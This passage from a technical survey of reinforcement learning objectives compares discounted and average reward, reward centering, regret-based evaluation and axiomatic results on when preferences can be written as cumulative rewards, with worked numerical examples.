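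Average reward can have the same ranking problem. Suppose someone locks the door between the two rooms, so the robot stays in the room where it starts. Searching the floor then has a gain of 3 from room A and 0 from room B, while searching the tables has 0 from A and 4 from B. Neither policy is better from both rooms, so the designer again has to weight the starting states. Naik and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a policy's long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where it starts.

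Ranking every pair of policies doesn't quite guarantee a best one, though they claim it does. If the network can only produce probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the robot with the open door can get arbitrarily close to 2 cans per step but never reach it. A policy that gets 1.999 cans per step is still good enough for most purposes.

The argument succeeds against the definition that requires the best value in every state, but it does not rule out discounting with a suitable choice of state weights. For an agent that runs indefinitely and can always return to earlier states, the most natural weights are how often it visits each state, and these give the average reward.

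### The discount factor as a tuning parameter

Researchers often train an agent on one objective and score it on another. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that most leading algorithms maximise a discounted sum, while the people who test them usually report total or average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher add that test runs usually have a fixed maximum length. If γ represented a real risk of termination, the lengths would be random. In such experiments, γ is a setting that researchers adjust to get a good undiscounted score.

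A lower γ can improve that score because it makes the agent's estimates less noisy. If each reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted sum from a single run has a standard deviation of 2.3 for a γ of 0.9, 7.1 for 0.99 and 22 for 0.999.

A related explanation, from Nan Jiang and colleagues in 2015, is that a lower γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, so an agent that plans with a model estimated from little data is less likely to overfit. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents with neural networks are generally more stable with γ below 1, even when the task itself has no discounting.

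### Subtracting the average reward

High discount factors also cause problems because they make every value large. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states, A, B and C, that the agent visits in a loop. The agent gets a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1. The table gives the discounted values before and after subtracting the average reward from every reward.

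| γ | A | B | C | A, centered | B, centered | C, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

With γ = 0.99, the values differ by at most about 2, but the agent has to learn that all of them are close to 100. A 2% error in one estimate could hide the difference between a good state and a bad one. Reward centering removes the shared part, g/(1 − γ), by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. The agent still maximises a discounted sum, and with exact calculations its best policy would not change.

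Naik and colleagues first tested this method on predicting the values of a fixed policy. The agent moved left or right at random along a row of seven states. Leaving the right end earned 7, leaving the left end earned 1, and both exits led back to the middle. They ran each setting 50 times for 50,000 steps, with γ at 0.9 and 0.99. Centering reduced the error in the estimated values much faster, especially at γ = 0.99, but the final error was slightly higher because the estimate of the average reward kept changing.

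They also trained Q-learning agents on the queuing task that Wan, Naik and Sutton used, and scored them on average reward per step. With centering, agents did well even when γ was very close to 1.

A running average is less reliable when an agent collects data with one policy to learn about another. In the seven-state task, an agent that went right 70% of the time estimated an average reward of about 0.5, although the policy it was learning about averaged 0.25. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so this error of 0.25 shifts them by 25 when γ is 0.99. The paper's remedy is to update the average with the error δ from Differential Q-learning, adapted to include γ.

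Larger tests gave less favourable results. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five standard discounted algorithms on 21 endless tasks, 15 with simulated robots and six based on Atari games. They ran each algorithm ten times per task, for 3 million steps on the robot tasks and 5 million on the Atari games, and scored it by reward rate. All five did poorly when γ was large or a large constant was added to the rewards.

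Centering helped all five algorithms. Their scores still fell as γ approached 1, though less sharply than without centering, so people still have to tune γ on these larger tasks. Results from small tasks alone would suggest that centering makes tuning unnecessary.

### Training on average reward directly

An agent can instead maximise average reward, which requires no γ. Adamczyk and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a widely used discounted algorithm, to do this. In soft actor-critic, one network chooses actions, another estimates their values, and the agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. The new version trains the agent to maximise its average reward plus this bonus.

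They tested it on six simulated robots, with 20 runs on each, and scored it on total reward per test episode. It learned faster and reached higher final scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms. These results show that it is a good average-reward algorithm, but they don't compare average reward with discounting. In a supplementary comparison with the original discounted algorithm, the new version also performed better on the robots tested.

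The clearest case for dropping the discount factor γ comes from a simulated swimming robot. The discounted algorithm scored poorly with the usual γ of 0.99. It could solve the task after careful tuning, but small changes in γ greatly affected its performance. The average-reward version did well without a γ to tune.

However, it requires choosing a different setting, the penalty for falling over. When a robot falls, the simulator puts it back in a starting position, and without a penalty the agent might fall too often. Adamczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty that adjusts to the size of recent rewards, but someone still has to choose its scale. They say that even how to define the best penalty is an open question.

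*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) shows how much this penalty can matter. In the usual version of one task, a simulated one-legged robot gets rewards for hopping forward, and its episode ends if it falls. When the same rewards continued after each fall, agents learned to move faster by diving forward, falling and starting again. In most runs their average reward was higher than that of agents trained on separate episodes, but their total reward per episode was much lower, at less than 1,000. Removing a constant part of the reward and adding a penalty for each fall fixed this, and both kinds of training then performed similarly.

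Wan and colleagues found the same trade-off but scored it differently. Agents trained on endless tasks, with a penalty of 10 for each fall, fell more often than agents trained on separate episodes but earned more reward between falls. They scored higher because the score was the reward rate over the whole run, including the penalties. Whether frequent falls count as success or failure therefore depends on what the designer wants. The designer has to build that preference into the reward, because neither objective determines how bad a fall is.

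Average reward also has weaker theoretical support. Tian and colleagues observe that convergence results for estimating a policy's values require more conditions with average reward than with discounting. Some exclude the simple case where values are stored in a table, and some have error bounds that get worse as the number of estimated parameters grows. Some average-reward algorithms are also difficult to combine with neural networks. When Xu and colleagues tried a version of RVI Q-learning on their sensor task, its performance varied widely with the choice of reference state.

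### What happens without resets

In most of the experiments above, the robots are reset. Wan and colleagues also tested four algorithms on five robot tasks without resets. On three of these tasks, none of the algorithms reliably learned to perform reasonably well. When the researchers added occasional random resets, soft actor-critic's improvement over random behaviour on the swimming task rose by 1,384%.

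Resets rescue an agent that is stuck in a bad state and keep it in a small region that it can learn about. Without resets, the angle of the swimming robot's front segment drifted to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. Replacing the angle with its equivalent within a single turn left the physics unchanged but improved soft actor-critic's performance by 1,027%. An agent can therefore fail at an endless task for reasons unrelated to discounting.

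### Agents that never revisit a situation

Average reward makes sense when an agent keeps returning to the same states. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption is wrong for an agent that has to keep learning throughout its life. If a fixed optimal policy existed and the agent found it, learning would be over. They also appeal to the "big world hypothesis", that the real world is far too complex for any agent in it to represent, so it seems to the agent to keep changing unpredictably.

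They also object to judging such an agent by its expected sum of rewards. Estimating an expected value requires many samples, and an agent that lives once can't reset the world or undo its earlier actions to collect them. They give the example of a reader, who can never return to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

Their alternative is to judge an agent by whether it would have done better, in the situations it actually encountered, by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. They call such a change a deviation. One example is "always use policy π, whatever you would otherwise have done". The regret for a deviation φ after T steps is

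(1/T) × Σ [ V_φ(h_t) − V(h_t) ]

Here h_t is the agent's history at step t, and the sum is over all steps up to T. V(h_t) is the expected discounted reward over the next H steps if the agent carries on as it is. V_φ(h_t) is the same quantity if the agent applies the deviation from then on. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero in the long run.

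In the two-room example with γ = 0.5 and a large H, suppose the robot always searches the floor. Switching to the tables would lose 1.33 in room A and gain 3.33 in room B. The robot is in each room half the time, so its regret is 1, and it should change its behaviour. The measure weights all situations equally, however late they occur, so starting in room A doesn't justify searching the floor forever.

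The measure doesn't always agree with average reward, because V is still a discounted sum. In the two-choice MDP, an agent that always goes left has a regret of (2γ⁴ − 1)/(5(1 − γ)) for not always going right, which is −0.18 at γ = 0.8 and 0.62 at γ = 0.9. So at γ = 0.8 the agent has no regret about going left, even though always going right would double its average reward. Bowling and Elelimy keep the expected discounted sum as the agent's goal and change only how we judge its performance, so someone still has to choose γ.

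They discuss three objections themselves. The first is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a deviation. They reply that the agent can estimate it from its own data by giving more weight to actions that the deviation would have made more likely. This requires the agent to act randomly enough that it sometimes takes those actions.

Another objection is that following a deviation from the beginning would have led the agent to different situations. The measure is deliberately limited to what the agent would have preferred in the situations it reached. This makes it possible to estimate regret, but it also hides irreversible mistakes. If the robot goes down the one-way staircase on its first step, it collects one can per step in the basement whatever it does, so no deviation would help from then on. The bad decision counts for less and less as T grows, and the regret goes to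 zero. The robot is hindsight rational although it has permanently reduced its average reward from 1.54 to 1.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that regret can't rank agents. Two agents in the same environment encounter different situations, so the one with lower regret may simply have had fewer opportunities to do better. They suggest using regret to check whether an agent is adapting well, and accept that public benchmarks may still need expected discounted reward. A designer choosing between two agents therefore still needs one of the older objectives.

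Tuning is also harder to justify for an agent with only one life. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that tuning an algorithm's settings over complete lifetimes uses information such an agent wouldn't have. This applies to both γ and the penalty for a fall. One of their ten goals for continually learning agents is that an agent should decide for itself how much delay matters, and revise this as conditions and priorities change. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent meets all ten.

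## When preferences can be written as cumulative reward

Discounted and average reward both assume that someone has already chosen the rewards. The reward hypothesis is the more basic claim that suitable rewards exist for every goal. Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences it holds for. Their main theorem covers an agent that has its own preferences and can calculate its reward from what it observes. They then adapt the theorem to preferences that belong to a separate designer.

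### Goals as preferences over histories

Suppose each of the office robot's transitions either brings in a can or doesn't, and call the two kinds "can" and "blank". A history is a list of transitions, such as (can, blank, can). The empty history, written ε, is the one in which nothing has happened yet. Because the robot can't control chance, it has to compare probability distributions over histories, called lotteries, as well as single histories. For example, one lottery gives (can, can) with probability 0.3 and (blank, blank) with probability 0.7.

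Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of all lotteries over finite histories, which doesn't depend on the environment. The environment and the policy determine how likely each history is, and the goal determines how good that history is. The robot can therefore keep the same goal when it moves to another building, but it has to work out again how to achieve it.

The alternative is to define a goal as a way of behaving, which can make the hypothesis trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider the goal of following a particular deterministic policy based on the current state. A reward of +1 for taking that policy's action and −1 for any other action always expresses this goal. But writing down this reward requires already knowing what to do in every state, so the agent has nothing to work out.

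### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for rational preferences between lotteries. Below, A, B and C are any lotteries, and the mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness means that, for any A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no preference between a just outcome and a merciful one, yet doesn't consider them equally good, violates it.

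Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to driving, and driving to the train violates transitivity and has no best option among the three.

Independence means that A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better.

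Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, someone who ranks chocolate above an apple and an apple above a banana might be indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of a banana.

People's preferences often violate these axioms, and so do some goals that seem sensible. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, preferences defined by expected utility in this way satisfy all four axioms.

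The break-even points determine the utilities. If we assign chocolate a utility of 1 and a banana 0, the apple has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace the apple in any lottery with the equivalent gamble, a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of a banana. An even chance of an apple or a banana is therefore as good as a 35% chance of chocolate and a 65% chance of a banana, so its utility is 0.35.

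Anything better than chocolate gets a utility above 1. If chocolate is exactly as good as a 25% chance of cake and a 75% chance of a banana, cake has a utility of 4. Allowing utilities above 1 matters for histories because the robot can always collect one more can, so there may be no best history to use as the top of the scale.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

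### Why a history-dependent reward is too easy

With a utility function, we can immediately construct a reward. If the agent has history h and then experiences transition t, let its reward be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the total is the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

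Suppose a robot's utility is the number of different rooms it has seen.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room entered | Kitchen | Office | Kitchen | Laboratory |
| Utility so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards add up to 3, as they should. But entering the kitchen earns 1 on the first step and 0 on the third, so calculating the reward requires a record of where the robot has been.

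The four axioms are therefore enough to make the reward hypothesis true if the reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues consider this result trivial. In general, calculating such a reward requires remembering the entire past, which a bounded agent or observer may not be able to do. The reward is also little more than the utility function written in another form. For example, with five kinds of transition there are nearly ten million histories of length ten, and each could need its own reward value.

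The more interesting question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, is enough to express the preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming methods such as value iteration, so they fit into many existing algorithms for planning and learning.

### Comparing the strength of preferences

Preferences seem to give only an order, but preferences between lotteries also contain information about strength. Suppose someone prefers A to B by exactly as much as they prefer C to D. In terms of utility, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Moving the negative terms to the other side and halving gives

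½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

Each side is the expected utility of a coin toss. So the person is indifferent between a toss for A or D and a toss for B or C, which we can check without assigning numbers to the outcomes.

The same method works for ratios. Suppose the preference for A over B is α times as strong as the preference for C over D, so u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)]. Rearranging and dividing by 1 + α shows that the person is indifferent between these two lotteries:

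- A with probability 1/(1 + α), and D with probability α/(1 + α)
- B with probability 1/(1 + α), and C with probability α/(1 + α)

Now let t·A be the lottery A with the transition t added at the beginning of every history. Discounting means that a difference matters less when it comes later. If the discount for t is γ(t), the preference for t·A over t·B should be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. Writing this as an indifference between lotteries gives a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires every transition t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between

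- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))

In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1, so each lottery gives an even chance of the two outcomes, one of which comes after t. The agent doesn't mind which outcome is delayed, even if it much prefers one to the other.

We can check the axiom for a robot that values a can at 1 and a blank at 0, and discounts by 0.9 after every transition. Let t be a can, A the history (can) and B the history (blank). The probabilities are 1/1.9 = 10/19 and 0.9/1.9 = 9/19, so we can treat each lottery as a draw from 19 tickets.

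| Lottery | On 10 tickets | On 9 tickets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (can, can), worth 1.9 | (blank), worth 0 | 19/19 = 1 |
| Second | (can, blank), worth 1 | (can), worth 1 | 19/19 = 1 |

The robot is indifferent, as the axiom requires. If t is a blank instead, both lotteries are worth 9/19. A robot that didn't discount would value (can, can) at 2 and prefer the first lottery in the table, while one with a discount of 0.5 would value it at 1.5 and prefer the second. So if the robot is indifferent with these numbers of tickets, its discount must be 0.9.

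### The Markov Reward Theorem

The main result of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition, and a utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

such that the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first transition plus the discounted utility of the rest.

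The proof in one direction is short.

1. The first four axioms provide a utility function u. Adding a constant to u changes nothing, so we can choose the constant that makes u(ε) = 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
2. Apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε. The agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, so their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).
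3. Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the other direction, suppose that such a reward and discount exist. The first four axioms hold because the agent maximises expected utility. The equation implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every history h, so the left side is the same for any two histories h₁ and h₂. Rearranging that equality gives the fifth axiom for single histories, and taking expectations extends it to lotteries.

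Applying the equation repeatedly gives the utility of a longer history. For three transitions it is

u(t₁, t₂, t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is an ordinary discounted sum, except that the discount can change from one transition to the next. Two numbers per transition, a reward and a discount, describe the preferences completely. With five kinds of transition, that makes ten numbers, whereas a history-dependent reward could need ten million for histories of length ten.

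The proof is short because the fifth axiom already contains most of the conclusion. Someone who doubts that goals reduce to rewards won't find the axiom obvious, since it restates a claim about discounted sums in terms of preferences. Restating it this way is still useful because we can test the axiom by asking an agent to choose between lotteries, without assuming that it has rewards.

The theorem also requires preferences that a policy ranking may never use. Its histories can have different lengths, so the agent must compare two cans in five steps with one can in two steps. These comparisons are why the rewards are unique up to a positive multiple, since adding 1 to every reward would make a blank step better than no step. If the discount is the same after every transition, adding 1 wouldn't change how policies rank, because it would raise all their totals by the same amount after any given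 number of steps.

### How preferences determine the discount

If an agent has its own preferences, they determine the discount, so we don't choose γ separately. Since a blank is worth 0, the history (blank, can) is worth γ(blank) × 1. To find γ(blank), we can ask the robot what chance of an immediate can, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as a certain can after a blank step. If the answer is 90%, γ(blank) is 0.9.

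More generally, for any history h that isn't exactly as good as the empty one,

γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)] / u(h)

The axiom requires this ratio to be the same for every such h. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, violates the axiom because its discount rate falls as the delay grows.

Bowling and colleagues outline an algorithm that finds the rewards and discounts from the break-even points of single transitions and of each transition followed by itself. For example, two cans in a row are worth 1.9 and one can is worth 1, so the discount after a can is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. However, we can't find the discount after a blank by repeating it, because two blanks are worth 0 whatever γ(blank) is. To find the discount after a transition with zero reward, we have to follow it with something of value, as in the question about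 the delayed can.

The answers to such questions decide which standard objective the agent has.

| Discount after each transition | Objective |
|---|---|
| 1 after every transition | Undiscounted total, including average-reward tasks |
| The same number below 1 after every transition | Ordinary discounted reward |
| 0 after a transition that ends the task, 1 after all others | Total reward for an episode |
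| Different numbers after different transitions | Discounting that depends on what happens |

In chess, for instance, checkmate would have a discount of 0, because nothing that happens later affects how good the game was. An example for the last row is a robot that is more likely to break down on the stairs than in a corridor. Its discount could be 0.9 after a step on the stairs and 0.99 after a step in the corridor. A can would then be worth 0.98 after two steps in the corridor, but 0.89 after one step in each place.

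*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) introduced discounts that depend on the transition, partly to treat episodic and continuing tasks in the same way. White observes that the usual description of a task mixes how the environment works with what the agent should achieve. With transition-based discounts, the same model of a building can be used for a robot whose task ends at the exit and for one that patrols forever, by changing only the rewards and discounts.

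### Comparing policies by their running totals

The theorem ranks lotteries over finite histories, but a policy in an endless task has no final history. Bowling and colleagues therefore need a rule that connects the two. Let Vₙ(π) be the expected discounted total that policy π collects in its first n steps, using the transition discounts. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if there is some step N such that

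Vₙ(π₁) ≥ Vₙ(π₂) for every n ≥ N

The same rule applies to the preferences themselves. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every n from some step onwards, the agent finds the first policy's lottery over n-step histories at least as good as the second's. Since Vₙ(π) is the expected utility of π's lottery, comparing policies by these preferences gives the same result as comparing them by Vₙ.

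The rule avoids infinite totals by comparing finite ones, so it ranks the canteen above the corridor. It also ranks the stream that alternates between +1 and −1 above a stream of zeros, because the alternating stream's running sum is never below zero.

With no discounting, the rule agrees with average reward whenever two averages differ. Suppose the averages are 0.4 and 0.2. From some step onwards, each running average is less than 0.1 from its limit, so the first stays above 0.3 and the second stays below 0.3. Each total is the running average times the number of steps, so the first total stays ahead too.

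The rule can also separate policies that have the same average. If two policies have equal averages and their biases exist as ordinary limits, the policy with the higher bias eventually stays ahead. In the two-choice MDP, always going right has the same average reward as going left only on the first million trips or only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but the rule ranks it above both.

### When neither policy stays ahead

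The rule doesn't rank every pair of policies. For example, without discounting, it can't rank a policy that repeatedly produces the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 against one that repeatedly produces 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy's total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second policy's total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| First policy's lead | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

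The first policy is ahead on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second on steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. *The syntax and semantics of goals* notes that the rule lets preferences go back and forth for a long time, provided they eventually settle. Here they never settle, so neither policy is at least as good as the other.

The agent's preferences over histories are nevertheless complete. After any fixed number of steps, it either prefers one policy's history to another's or finds them equally good. But this doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of the policies themselves. If an agent can choose between these two patterns every four steps, no policy is at least as good as all the others, because any change that raises the total reward after the first step of a pattern lowers it by the same amount after the third.

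This is consistent with the theorem, because the preferences and the rewards leave the same pairs unranked. But an agent that has to choose between unranked policies may need a further criterion. The two policies tie on average reward, which is 0.5 for both, and on bias, which is 0 for both in the version that averages the running sums. With any constant discount factor γ below 1, the first policy has the higher discounted return, by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), or about 0.055 when γ is 0.9. It is therefore also better under Blackwell's criterion.

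Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as one simple way to handle infinite sequences and point to alternatives by Matthew Sobel in 1975 and Silviu Pitis in 2019. The five axioms don't determine which rule to use, so choosing one adds an assumption about what the goal means.

### Earlier routes to a varying discount

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already connected rational preferences with discounts that aren't constant. As Bowling and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that a fixed discount can't express every preference we might consider rational, and it adds three axioms to the original four to characterise when a discount that depends on the state and action is rational. Even an ordinary episodic task with discounting shows the problem with a fixed discount, since its discount is constant during the episode and zero at the end.

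Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count Pitis's additions as two axioms and an assumption, and replace them with a single axiom. Pitis's agent has preferences over pairs of a state and a policy, which form a large continuous space. Theirs has preferences over lotteries of finite histories in a Markov environment, and histories are easier to list and compare. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that

t·A is at least as good as t·B exactly when A is at least as good as B

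for any A and B that can follow t. An agent can then ignore what has already happened when it compares possible futures. This resembles Koopmans's stationarity postulate for consumption programmes.

Memorylessness seems much weaker than a statement about ratios of preference strength, but it leads to almost the same equation. For a fixed t, consider the function that gives each lottery A the number u(t·A). By memorylessness, it ranks lotteries in the same order as u. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiple, so there must be numbers r(t) and m(t), with m(t) above zero, such that

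u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A)

I think this is a better argument for the reward hypothesis than the fifth axiom alone. A sceptic may reasonably ask why preferences should satisfy an equation about discounts, but the idea that a shared past shouldn't affect a comparison is easier to judge.

The multiplier m(t) can be greater than 1. For instance, if one transition doubles the number of robots, each later success may count twice as much. Bowling and colleagues limit their discount to at most 1, so they exclude this case.

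They also allow a discount of zero, which memorylessness doesn't. If checkmate has a discount of zero, the agent is indifferent between (checkmate, can) and (checkmate, blank), although it prefers (can) to (blank). This violates memorylessness, under which a shared first transition can't erase a preference. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent for any discount of zero or more, but their proof assumes a discount above zero, and the equivalence holds only in that case. Memorylessness therefore doesn't cover episodes that end through a zero discount.

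### When rewards simply add up

Memorylessness still permits some odd preferences. Suppose a robot chooses a fast or careful route, then chooses whether to search or wait. The fast route earns 2 but has a multiplier of 0.1, perhaps because it usually damages the robot. The careful route earns 1 and has a multiplier of 1. Searching is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8.

| First choice | Then search | Then wait |
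|---|---|---|
| Fast, reward 2, multiplier 0.1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| Careful, reward 1, multiplier 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

Taken alone, the fast route is better than the careful one, and searching is better than waiting. But the fast route combined with searching is worth only 3, less than the 9 for the careful route combined with waiting.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with a stronger axiom, additivity. It applies when two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a part that begins with the same history. Replacing that history with another in both lotteries must not change which lottery is better, even if the remaining parts of the lotteries differ.

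Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1. A coin toss between a history h and the empty history is as good as itself, so we can write the same toss on both sides of a comparison, with h first on the left and ε first on the right. The shared beginning of these first parts is empty, and additivity lets us replace it with t. The toss between t·h and ε must therefore be as good as the toss between t and h. Equating their expected utilities and doubling gives

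r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) isn't zero. If every possible continuation has zero utility, the multiplier has no effect and we can also set it to 1.

The result is the undiscounted sum in the reward hypothesis. Additivity lets an agent improve each part of a history separately, since what happens in one part never changes how much another part matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this consequence may be easier to check for a given task than the axiom itself, although passing the check doesn't prove additivity.

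A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, applies when only the final result matters. The utility of a history is then the value of its last state minus that of its first. Chess and freestyle swimming are examples, unlike gymnastics and diving, where judges care about how the athlete gets to the end.

### Preferences that allow a fixed discount

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a single discount factor. By the theorem, this is enough to represent preferences over histories when the fifth axiom holds with the same γ(t) for every transition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the axiom to an agent that already receives a basic signal, such as the number of cans at each step, but aims for something other than the highest average discounted sum of that signal. For example, it may aim for a sum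 close to a target.

Let G and G′ be two random discounted sums. A blank step before G turns it into γG. The axiom, called fixed discount indifference, requires a single number α, above 0 and at most 1, such that the agent is always indifferent between

- γG with probability 1/(1 + α), and G′ with probability α/(1 + α)
- γG′ with probability 1/(1 + α), and G with probability α/(1 + α)

This has the same form as temporal γ-indifference after a blank step, but the agent's utility has a discount of α, which need not equal the basic signal's discount of γ.

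If the agent also satisfies the first four axioms, it has a utility f(c) for each possible sum c. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the new axiom holds exactly when

f(γc) − f(0) = α[f(c) − f(0)] for every c

One blank step must therefore shrink the difference between any sum's utility and the utility of a zero sum by the same factor, α. For f(c) = −|c|, which penalises distance from zero, α equals γ. For f(c) = −c², α is γ², so a discount of 0.9 on the signal becomes 0.81 on the utility. The exponential utility e^(θc) has no suitable α if γ is below 1. This fits Pitera and Stettner's finding that discounted agents with such utilities become less sensitive to risk over time.

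When the condition holds, an agent can use an ordinary fixed-discount reward if it keeps track of one extra quantity, called the stock. The stock starts at a chosen value. At each step, the agent adds the new signal and divides by γ, so that the stock stays on the same scale as future signals. If the stock goes from C to C′, the reward is

αf(C′) − f(C) + (1 − α)f(0)

With no discounting, γ and α can both be 1, and the reward is then f(C′) − f(C). This is the change in utility, as in the history-dependent reward, but the agent has to remember only the stock.

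Suppose a robot should collect exactly two cans. Let its stock c start at −2, let its utility be −|c|, and let the reward for each can be the change in utility. The first two cans raise the stock to −1 and then to 0, and each earns a reward of 1. A third can raises the stock to 1 and earns −1. A reward based only on the latest can would not work, because a can's value depends on how many came before, but the reward can be computed from the stock.

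In endless discounted tasks, the theorem also requires that f never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the sum. This holds for −|c| but not for −c². In tasks of limited length, the constructed rewards need only have bounded expected size. If they do and the task is undiscounted, every expected utility works, because with γ = 1 the requirement on f holds automatically with α = 1. Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no reward based on the state and the stock can reproduce an objective with a fixed discount if the objective isn't an expected utility, or if a common delay can change how it ranks two sums.

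## Preferences that maximising an expected total cannot express

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms apply to goals, not to the behaviour of people who pursue them, so human mistakes don't count against the reward hypothesis. The harder cases are goals that break an axiom but still seem reasonable after some thought, and there is at least one for each of the first four axioms.

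### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that every goal makes this possible. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, there may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast.

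Someone who can't compare the walk with the breakfast may look indifferent between them, but we can distinguish the two cases by making the walk slightly better, for example with nicer weather. If the walk and the breakfast were equally good, the walk is now better, but if they were incomparable, they probably still are. No utility function can represent this incomparability, because it would have to give the breakfast the same utility as the walk in both kinds of weather, while giving the walk a higher utility in nicer weather.

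An agent can act on an incomplete ranking by taking any option that no other option beats. The usual defence of completeness, that an agent has to do something and treats whatever it chooses as at least as good as the rest, leaves out this possibility. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its designer might call one driving style better than another only if it is at least as good on all three counts. Many pairs of styles would then be unranked, and the taxi may use any style that no other style beats. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

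A designer who gives the taxi a single reward ranks those pairs anyway and fixes an exchange rate between minutes and energy, perhaps without noticing. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing a goal, but they don't conclude that designers should give up rewards.

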